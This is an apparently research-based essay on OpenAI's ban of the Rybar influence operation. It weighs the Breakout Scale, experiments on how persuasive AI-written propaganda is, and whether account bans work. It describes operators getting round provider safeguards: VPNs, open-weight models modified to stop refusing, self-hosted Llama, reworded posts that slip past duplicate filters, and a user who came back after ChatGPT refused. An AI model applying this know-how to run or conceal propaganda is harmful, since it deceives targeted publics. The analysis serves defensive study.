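Rybar had far more followers than Trolling Stone or No Bell, but those two operations ranked higher because real news sites in Argentina and several African countries published some of their articles. Nimmo reasons that a news outlet lends an operation its readers and, if it takes the material at face value, its credibility. A reader who would ignore an unknown Facebook Page may trust the same text in the Sunday Independent.

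That is a good reason to treat a published article as more serious than a tweet, but it is little guide to how many people read the article. OpenAI gave no readership figures for the articles. A regional website may have fewer visitors than an X account with over 600,000 followers has, yet it would still rank a category higher on the scale. Nimmo's examples of Category 4 include journalists who picked up an operation's material on their own, whereas No Bell's user wrote whole articles that websites printed under a false name. OpenAI could not confirm why the Argentine sites accepted theirs. If someone paid for the space, the articles would be better evidence that the operation had a budget than that it had achieved a breakout. OpenAI placed both at the low end of the category, which suggests that it did not consider them strong examples.

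### Spread and belief

The scale is usually criticised for measuring how far material spreads and not whether anyone believes it. Brookings presented this as an advantage in its introduction to a video interview, *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*, noting that analysts could rate an operation without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people it targeted. Nimmo wrote of "potential impact" and warned that the scale did not measure an operation's actual effect on a society. He defended it on the grounds that propaganda cannot influence people who never see it. A lack of viewers is therefore a sign of failure, although having viewers does not prove success. On that basis, analysts can dismiss the Chinese videos with four views without an audience survey.

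The scale is also meant to help investigators decide what to do while their information is incomplete. Nimmo thought they might keep watching an operation in Category 1 or 2, but should act urgently on one in Category 5 or 6. For Category 3, he suggested that the best first step might be to tell the platforms but not the public, because press coverage could push the operation into Category 4. OpenAI did publicise Fish Food, but only after banning the accounts, and the coverage was about the deception, so it was hardly uncritical.

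EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact* compares six frameworks and supports part of this defence. It found that only the Breakout Scale and EU DisinfoLab's own index gave clear instructions for measuring impact and some way of flagging urgent cases. It also found that the Breakout Scale gives more weight to reach than to harm, and that on social media it counts platforms rather than views or shares. Counting platforms makes ratings harder to inflate with bought views, but it also means that a rating cannot distinguish a tweet with 150,000 views from one with 57.

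A newer objection is that some operations do not need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that try to go viral but fails for those that work through personal contact or by joining a community. Its example comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). A commercial operator used the company's model, Claude, to run more than 100 fake accounts for clients in several countries and to decide when each account should like, share or comment on other people's posts. None of the content went viral, but the accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, and Anthropic believed the aim was lasting contact of this kind.

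This objection is weaker against the rating of Fish Food. The main user's comments were posted publicly, several of them on accounts with large followings, and OpenAI described no attempt to build relationships with individual readers. For such broadcasts, spread at least measures what the operators were trying to achieve.

Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026), in *Maps Without Destinations?*, reject spread as a measure of influence. They call the number of views "a very weak indicator", because a person can see a message without taking it in, take it in without believing it, and believe it without acting on it. They define influence as the difference between what people did after an operation and what they would probably have done without it. By this definition, a story that millions see may have little effect, and a story can matter despite a small audience if it reaches people who are already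 close to acting.

By that standard, even REST's 3.11 million views are not evidence of influence. President Sandu's party kept its majority in Moldova's September 2025 election, but this does not prove the TikTok video failed, because nobody knows how its viewers would have voted without seeing it.

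## Experiments and field studies: what AI adds to propaganda

Researchers can find out whether a text changes minds only by comparing people who read it with similar people who did not. Several teams have done this with AI-written propaganda and political messages, and one has measured how a propaganda site's output changed when it adopted AI. None tested the Rybar texts, which were short posts in several languages on accounts that already had followers. Each result applies to Fish Food only to the extent that the texts and readers studied resemble Rybar's.

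### GPT-3 against real propaganda

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues compared real covert propaganda with versions by GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. They took six English articles, 151 to 308 words long, from campaigns that journalists or researchers had traced to Russia or Iran. They had GPT-3 write three new versions of each article from one or two sentences containing its main point, with three unrelated propaganda articles as a style guide.

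In December 2021, 8,221 Americans each read articles on two of the topics and said whether they agreed with the main claims. They also rated the claims on the other four topics without reading anything, which gave the researchers a baseline.

| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all versions | 43.5% |
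| GPT-3 articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| Better-written prompts, best of three versions | 52.7% |

The last figure overstates how well the model did, because the researchers chose the "best" version of each article by checking which one had won the most agreement. A propagandist would not know that before publishing, and some of those versions probably scored highest by luck. It is fairer to conclude that GPT-3 came within a few points of the original, and that a little human editing closed most of the gap.

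The increase of about 20 points over the baseline is also a poor guide to how persuasive a Rybar post could be. Some of the claims were obscure, such as one that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall, and respondents answered right after reading. People who follow accounts that post about Ukraine have usually made up their minds already. The experiment used genuine Russian propaganda, but only as English articles. The team chose articles partly because language models tended to do worse as texts got longer, so short comments should have been easier to write.

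### A propaganda site before and after AI

In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied DC Weekly, a site that was part of a real Russian influence operation. It posed as an American news site until the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. It had helped spread an invented story, repeated by members of the US Congress, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Most of its articles were filler that made the site look like a real newspaper.

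Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied the filler from other outlets, mainly RT and the American site The Gateway Pundit, sometimes replacing the outlet's name with DC Weekly's. After that date, they had GPT-3 rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the operators carelessly published notes that the model had added to its answers. According to one note, the article "adopts a cynical tone when discussing the US government". Other notes contained importance scores for stories, so the operators were apparently also using AI to choose material.

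The team collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times what it had been in the busier part of the earlier period. (The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the increase.)

It is hard to know how much of the rise AI caused, because there was no comparison site and Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operators may have changed other things at the same time. Copying an article takes less work than having a model rewrite it, so faster writing cannot explain the rise. A more likely explanation is that the operators automated more of the process, from picking a story to posting it. Nobody outside the operation knows how many people worked on the site, so output per person is unknown.

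The evidence on breadth is weaker than it first appears, because it measures the mix of topics within each article rather than the range of topics across the site. The researchers used a statistical model that sorts vocabulary into 28 topics and estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic. They then calculated each article's entropy, which is zero if the article covers a single topic and rises as it spreads more evenly over several. A site that covered twenty subjects, one per article, would therefore still score zero. The average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55 percent, which the paper overstates as "almost twice".

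There is better evidence that the site widened its focus. Its sources became more varied, and the team used a second model to score articles by subject. Between June and October, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the team accounted for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. But the score for US domestic news fell, so the site changed its focus as well as widening it.

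To test persuasiveness, the team showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten copied articles published before the switch and ten AI versions published after it. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' claims. The copied ones did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Doing about as well is a respectable result for the AI versions, since the copied text came from writers at established outlets.

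Like Fish Food, DC Weekly was a real operation with similar politics, but it needed a steady supply of articles to look genuine, while Rybar already had a real website and a large channel. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same before-and-after calculation for Rybar without knowing how much text the banned users generated.

### Shorter messages

Most experiments on short political texts use a paragraph or two about a policy, which is closer to a Telegram post than to a tweet. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, conducted with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 moved support for a policy by about two to four points on a 0-to-100 scale. For a smoking ban, AI messages raised support by 3.6 points and messages by ordinary people raised it by 3.4. For an assault weapons ban,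 the increases were 1.8 points for AI messages and 2.4 for those by people. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested whether larger models persuade better. The study was published as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They had 24 models write 720 messages of roughly 150 to 250 words and showed them to part of a sample of 25,982 Americans. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the researchers' own writing. Larger models did better, but seemingly because small ones sometimes wrote incoherently or off topic. Once a model could reliably stay on topic, extra size added little. Some models small enough to run on a good desktop computer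 did about as well as the best commercial ones of early 2024, so an operator had little to gain in persuasiveness from using ChatGPT.

In newer results, AI is slightly more persuasive than ordinary writers. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked people in Britain to write an opinion paragraph, then gave them a version by Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT to edit. Participants left the AI version unchanged about three-quarters of the time. In June 2026, a separate group of 7,996 readers moved 1.4 points further towards the writer's position after reading AI-assisted paragraphs than after reading the writers' own.

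Within that average, the AI's lead was 2.9 points where it had greatly changed how the writer came across, for instance by making them seem more confident or better informed, but the researchers found no significant lead where it had changed little. A professional propagandist presumably sounds confident without help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI text in experiments is at least as convincing as text by non-experts and can match that of experts. An outlet with experienced writers, such as Rybar, would therefore probably gain little or no persuasiveness per post from using AI.

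AI could also make it easier to write a different comment for each account's audience. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, based on two experiments with about 3,700 people in May 2024, found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one. Live conversation may be more effective, since *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour. OpenAI did not report that the Rybar users deployed chatbots to talk to anyone.

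None of these experiments used an account that readers had chosen to follow, which was the most important factor in Fish Food's reach. Followers may trust a familiar account more than an anonymous paragraph in a survey, which would make its posts more persuasive. But they may also agree with the account already, in which case its posts would do little to change their views. Survey participants also read the whole message because researchers pay them to, while people scrolling through X may look at it for only a second.

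### Many posts from one source

*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied repetition and is the experiment closest to Fish Food's batches. The researchers started with tweets that two American disinformation campaigns had copied and pasted in 2020, one about a "stolen" election and one about a planned pandemic. ChatGPT reworded the tweets, making their vocabulary 44 percent more varied with little change in meaning. Then 1,200 Americans looked at sets of ten posts. For one group, seven posts repeated a campaign message word for word. Another group saw seven reworded versions, and a control group saw neither.

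Compared with the control group, people who saw the reworded posts thought that more of the public agreed with the campaign's false story. The effect of identical posts was about 70 percent as large and not statistically significant, but it also did not differ significantly from the effect of the reworded posts. The experiment is some evidence that repetition makes a claim look popular, but very little evidence that AI rewording strengthens the effect. Neither kind of repetition made participants as a whole more likely to believe the claims. Republicans were more inclined to believe them from the start, and the reworded posts shifted their beliefs more than Democrats'.

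Rewording had a clearer benefit for sharing. Participants who saw identical posts were less willing to share one than the control group was, perhaps because the repetition annoyed them. The researchers found no such drop among participants who saw reworded posts.

Rybar's main user likewise supplied separate accounts with differently worded posts. But the participants saw seven versions on one page, while someone who followed only one of the six X accounts would probably have seen one version. The posts could give a false impression of consensus only to people who followed more than one account. Some readers may well have followed two or three, since several of the accounts belong to the circle around Storm-1516.

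Comments under someone else's post can also influence readers. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, placed pairs of comments by real users beneath a racial justice organisation's Facebook posts and showed them to about a million Americans. Opposing comments raised the number of reactions, comments and shares by 43 percent, from a very low base. In a linked survey experiment, opposing comments cut donations to the organisation by 7.2 percent. Supportive comments had little effect on engagement or donations.

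OpenAI called the main user's texts "comments", but the matches it published were tweets and Telegram posts, and it reported none beneath posts by Rybar's opponents. The tweets and posts about REST Media promoted the article they linked to, so they were closer to supportive comments. Their value was probably in bringing the link to new readers, which the Facebook experiment did not test.

### Translation and detection

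Translation may have been the most useful thing ChatGPT did for the Rybar users, who typed in Russian and published in English and Spanish. There is little research on how propagandists use AI translation. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed people in Taiwan and India, including influencers, political consultants and people who work against propaganda. They concluded that AI made it easier to communicate across languages and evade detection. DC Weekly's operators also used AI to translate Russian state media stories into English. This is good evidence that propagandists find AI translation useful, but it doesn't show how well the translated text persuades.

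Two experiments offer indirect evidence, though neither covers Spanish. In Röttger and colleagues' study, AI help roughly quadrupled the odds that a reader would take the writer for a native English speaker. The writers all lived in Britain. AI generally changed impressions most where a person's own writing had made the weakest impression, so a Russian with poor English might gain more. But fluency may matter less for persuasion. The original propaganda that Goldstein and colleagues used contained typos and grammatical errors, yet it persuaded readers about as well as the cleaner text that GPT-3 wrote from corrected prompts.

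Readers are bad at recognising AI text. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people in five English-speaking countries could not tell GPT-3's tweets from real users' tweets. Bai and colleagues asked participants who had probably written the message they read, and 94.4 percent of those who read an AI message chose some kind of human, as did 94.7 percent of those who read a human one. Both studies used models now several generations old.

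Software did little better with the reworded tweets. Most of the five detectors that Dash and colleagues tried barely beat chance, and one caught fewer than 5 percent of the AI-written posts. Even a reliable warning might not make such posts much less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which labels had no such effect.

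Careless operators still leave evidence that they used AI. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) uses leaked prompts and repeated wording as signs of AI generation in French articles attributed to Storm-1516. OpenAI did not need such clues for the Rybar comments because it could search its own records.

### Cheaper, or different

One view is that AI mainly lowers costs for people who already produce propaganda. OpenAI took this position in October 2025, when it wrote that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". Most of the persuasion research supports this view, finding that AI text persuades about as well as human text, bigger models add little, and tailoring has no clear benefit. OpenAI's comparison of the six tweets also supports it.

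The opposing view is that almost unlimited cheap text lets an operation do things that a small team could not do before. DC Weekly is the best example. Its filler made a handful of invented stories look like the work of a busy newsroom, and after the site was exposed, its operators quickly set up similar ones. The sharing results also support this view, because posts with varied wording avoided a penalty that copied posts incurred. Varied wording also helps posts get past filters that look for duplicates. The people Daepp and colleagues interviewed in Taiwan worried less about any single lie than about operations distorting how common an opinion appears to be.

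AI can also help with tasks other than writing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. Such automation might eventually let one person run more fake accounts, an effect that experiments on single messages cannot measure.

For Fish Food, the first view fits the published evidence better. Rybar already had writers, an audience and, according to the American and British listings, staff for foreign-language resources. OpenAI reported no automation. ChatGPT seems to have done the work of a translator and a junior copywriter, while readers came through the accounts that posted the comments. But this judgment depends heavily on how much the main user generated. A fluent writer could produce seven tweets in half an hour, but seven hundred a day would take a sizable staff. OpenAI has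 not said which is closer to the actual output.

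## Earlier and later cases: what banning accounts changes

OpenAI did not report what the Rybar users did after the ban, so the best guide is what happened to other operations after OpenAI banned their accounts or its models refused to help.

A ban closes users' ChatGPT accounts, but it does not remove posts they have already copied to X or Telegram, or the accounts that published them. The banned users can also try to sign up again under another name. OpenAI can share "indicators", such as email addresses, that help other companies find the same people on their own services. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had shared indicators with partners after banning groups that were developing malware, but it did not mention doing so in the Rybar case. OpenAI also publishes some cases, which it says should help companies, governments and the public recognise similar operations.

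### The rules and the ways round them

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid using the company's services to "manipulate or deceive people", and specifically ban deceit, impersonation, political campaigning and foreign or domestic election interference. They do not use the term "influence operation". Users who break the rules may lose access, though they can appeal. The current version took effect on 20 November 2026, nine months after OpenAI announced the Rybar ban, but its list of changes since October 2025 includes none to these rules.

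The main user's comments fit the ban on deceit because separate accounts posted them as their own. The proposal for an election interference team fits the ban on foreign election interference, even if the user only wanted it edited. The campaigning rule fits less well, because OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as mass-produced messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and general praise of Russia doesn't meet that definition. The comments on REST's article about Moldova come closer, because they appeared a month before an election and the rule covers implied advocacy. None of these rules clearly covers translating a signed Rybar post for Rybar's own channel.

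OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* does not list Russia, Belarus or China. OpenAI may block or suspend the accounts of people who sign in from an unsupported country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. The company is stricter about payment, and says it will block anyone who pays with a method from outside the supported countries.

Users can get round the location check with a VPN, as did the operators behind the Burke Institute posts that OpenAI exposed in August 2026. A VPN doesn't solve the payment problem, but they can use the free version or borrow a foreign card. People who work for Rybar abroad don't need to hide their location. OpenAI's list of supported countries includes Germany, where the two men in the Czech recording lived, and all four African countries named in the main user's prompts.

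### Stop News comes back

The clearest case of users returning after a ban is "Stop News". OpenAI exposed this operation in October 2024, when its users were writing in English, French and Russian for social media accounts and for websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. A year later, OpenAI reported banning more accounts that were generating text for sites with the same identities.

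The operators had also started making short videos. They pasted a long Russian text into ChatGPT and asked for a script, then a French translation, then a description and hashtags. For the most elaborate videos, they cut the script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a prompt for each, apparently for another company's video generator. Some videos featured an AI-generated newsreader that OpenAI's models do not seem to have produced. OpenAI could not establish which company's tools the operators had used.

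OpenAI did not say when the operators returned to ChatGPT, so the ban may have kept them away for anywhere from a few days to most of a year. Their newsreader was already praising Russia on TikTok in January 2025, three months after they were first exposed.

The operation reached few people. Its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its TikTok videos drew between 87 and 63,300 views each. OpenAI also lowered its rating of Stop News from Category 3 to Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, but not because of the ban. The higher rating had relied on apparent partnerships with British websites. Later research found that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add material without the sites' knowledge.

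The No Bell operation had also survived earlier removals. OpenAI's investigators found references to Facebook Pages about Zambia and Namibia that a previous takedown had removed, as well as three new Pages with almost no followers. The operation's user worked with both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The user once asked ChatGPT to alter an image that Gemini had apparently made, and the result became the banner of a Page about Kenya. When someone already uses two companies' models, a ban by one company does not by itself stop them from using the other's.

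It is unclear how typical these cases are. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but did not say how many had come back. It can only count the returning networks it recognises, so an operator who came back with a better disguise would look the same in its reports as one who gave up.

### A refusal that did not stop a campaign

The best-documented case of a campaign going ahead without ChatGPT followed a refusal by the model rather than an account ban. In mid-October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation against Sanae Takaichi, shortly before she became Japan's first female prime minister. Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia.

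The user already had an outline with six parts. Operators would post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi, attack her position on immigration, and stir up anger over the cost of living. They would also accuse her of far-right leanings, direct public anger toward American tariffs to distract from relations with China, and spread favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia. For the immigration part, the user suggested emailing complaints to Japanese politicians from accounts in the names of invented foreign residents.

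ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user did not continue the conversation. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. The report covered the first five parts of the outline, left out Inner Mongolia, and claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support. From late October, a hashtag named in the report, meaning "right-wing symbiont", appeared in a small number of posts on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv.

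The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all. The user had wanted advice on an existing plan, which colleagues could carry out without that advice. Other reports by the user mentioned running the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen locally, so the unit had alternatives. OpenAI did not show, however, that either model was used for the Takaichi plan.

OpenAI learned what happened next because the user still had an account. This is an argument against banning people as soon as they ask for something forbidden, since a closed account provides no more information. But the model may keep helping them until they are banned. This user had ChatGPT edit reports on many other operations before OpenAI closed the account.

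### Models on the operators' own machines

Banning an account does not stop its owner from using an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download. Users can run such a model on their own computers, where no company sees their prompts, and can modify it so that it no longer refuses requests.

At least one Russian operation very likely runs an AI model on its own servers. The American security company Recorded Future uses the name CopyCop for the network of fake news sites that John Mark Dougan runs from Moscow, and treats it as the same operation as Storm-1516. Its 2025 report *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* concludes that the network writes its articles with self-hosted, uncensored versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. The network had added at least 200 websites in 2025, on top of 94 aimed at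 Germany, and had begun to publish in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

Much of the evidence comes from Dougan. At a Moscow round table in January 2025, he complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news. He said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to retrain Western models on, and mentioned an uncensored Llama. In an interview with French media, his screen showed code that called Ollama, a program for running models locally. Recorded Future also found a login page for such a system at a web address tied to him.

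The company has weaker evidence for naming two particular versions of Llama. It relied partly on model output accidentally left in a published article, which gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. The closest match has a cutoff of March 2023, and the cutoffs stated in models' output are often wrong.

According to the U.S. Treasury, a Moscow group called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise built a server for its AI tools with money from the GRU. The stated purpose was to avoid foreign web-hosting services that would block the group's activity. Being blocked by a web host is slightly different from being banned by an AI company, but a server in Russia avoids both.

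CopyCop is good evidence that an operation can manage without ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that bans drive operators away from it. DC Weekly, an earlier site in the same network, used GPT-3 in 2023. Dougan's stated reason for wanting an alternative was that Western models were biased against Russia, not that OpenAI had banned him.

Recorded Future argues that using local models lowered the quality of the network's output. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and several CopyCop articles contain leftover model output, such as requests for clarification or statements about what the model cannot do. But DC Weekly's operators left similar text in their articles when they were using GPT-3, so carelessness explains at least part of the problem. Recorded Future (2024) noticed fewer of these traces, as well as changes to the network's hosting, after researchers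 and journalists exposed the network. By February 2025 the traces were appearing again.

A network like Rybar could make the same switch. It has technical staff, and the persuasion experiments suggest that its posts would be almost as persuasive if a smaller model wrote them. It could also open an account with another AI company to produce short comments and translations.

### What bans cost the operators

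A ban may be worthwhile even if it isn't permanent, as long as it makes an operation slower, more expensive or easier to notice. The Stop News operation provides some evidence of this, since its operators generated far fewer images after it was first exposed. OpenAI saw the change in its records, and VIGINUM, the French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, independently found that the use of AI images had "fallen drastically".

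VIGINUM published its findings in June 2025. EEAS's *African initiative* (2025) describes VIGINUM's joint report with the EU's diplomatic service and the British Foreign Office on the Russian agency African Initiative. According to Bukedde's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts*, VIGINUM thought African Initiative had probably subcontracted the fake news sites to a web marketing company. This fits OpenAI's impression of a commercial operator, whose staff also used ChatGPT to write advertisements for unlicensed online gambling.

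VIGINUM also found that the sites seemed to have been inactive since December 2024, as The Brussels Times' *French agency denounces Russian disinformation initiative in Africa* also reports. The apparent halt came two months after OpenAI's first report and four months after Meta announced removing related Facebook accounts. This is the best evidence that exposure disrupted the operation, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from OpenAI's ban and how much from Meta's removals. A contractor might also have stopped because its client stopped paying. The pause did not last, since OpenAI later found the operators writing for the same news brands again.

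Spreading the work over several companies' tools also took effort and introduced mistakes, though these are small problems for a business with paying clients. A caption in one French video used "ces" instead of "ses". The two words sound alike, and ChatGPT's translation had the right one, so OpenAI inferred that someone had transcribed the caption from the audio and that nobody with good French had checked it.

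### Leads and warnings

Bans have a stronger record as a source of leads. In 2024 OpenAI banned an operation it called "A2Z". The following year, Anthropic exposed an influence operation that used Claude, and OpenAI linked it to the same actor. OpenAI's ban did not keep the actor off another company's model, though OpenAI did not say whether the actor moved because of the ban or had used both all along. But OpenAI could make the connection only because Anthropic had described the operation publicly in detail.

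In No Bell, Meta gave OpenAI a lead, OpenAI published the false expert's name, and Code for Africa traced the articles and contacted editors. Vanguard reports that some of the articles had reached MSN, Microsoft's news portal. The newspapers that withdrew articles did more to reduce the articles' reach than closing one ChatGPT account could have.

The Burke Institute case is a good test of the effect of publicity because the ban itself changed so little. OpenAI's models had not written the institute's website, and 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from it were copied from elsewhere. The site's main original product was an index of national sovereignty that portrayed Russia favourably. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the site on X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram. The institute gave an address in Israel, and the operators told ChatGPT to hide any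 sign that they were Russian.

OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category 3. Most of its posts drew few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. One operator had used ChatGPT to make logos for a dozen such channels, aimed at audiences in Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the site was still online two days after OpenAI published the case. The site had corrected one of its false credits, replacing Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, with Kate Hooper, one of the real authors, on an article about migration. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University whom the site listed as an expert, told Fortune that she had no association with the institute. Another listed author learned of the site only when Fortune called.

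Anyone who looks up the Burke Institute can now find OpenAI's account of it. For an organisation that depends on seeming respectable, that may matter more than losing a tool for writing posts. But the operators can also learn from the account which habits gave them away. In several cases, users asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes after online discussions had made them a well-known sign of AI writing.

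### Rybar's audience after the ban

Rybar's main Telegram channel had about 1.4 million subscribers, according to OpenAI's February report. By October 2026, when Montenegro expelled Zvinchuk, it had more than 1.5 million, according to an Associated Press report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Both figures are rounded, so the increase could be well under or well over 100,000.

This does not show that the ban failed, because nobody knows how many subscribers the channel would have gained without it. The channel passed 1.1 million subscribers in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. ChatGPT later generated some of its Russian posts, but its writers had worked without it before and could do so again. News from the front, quarrels with foreign governments and how Telegram fares in Russia could all affect the number of subscribers.

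The ban was more likely to affect Rybar's work in English and Spanish and the comments posted by accounts with no declared tie to it. A better test would count how often those accounts posted before and after they lost the text from ChatGPT, and check whether they kept publishing sets of similar comments on the same day. Even this would be difficult, because OpenAI announced the ban on 25 February but did not say when it had closed the accounts. It was already examining the matching X posts on 26 January, the date of its follower counts, so a fall in posting in early February may or may not be an effect of the ban.

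OpenAI's August study of the Burke Institute does not mention Rybar. This is weak evidence that the Rybar users stayed off ChatGPT, since the study covers one operation and OpenAI might have missed new accounts. The ban also did not remove any part of Rybar's distribution. REST had kept publishing for six months after researchers tied it to Rybar.

The main user probably lost little more than the time it took to find another model. The disclosure of the African proposals may have hurt Rybar more. A company that sells covert campaigns has to promise its clients secrecy, and prospective clients can now read that an American company saw Rybar's list of services and its budget. Some may have gone elsewhere, though others may have seen OpenAI's report as Zvinchuk saw the $10 million reward, as proof that Rybar was worth hiring.
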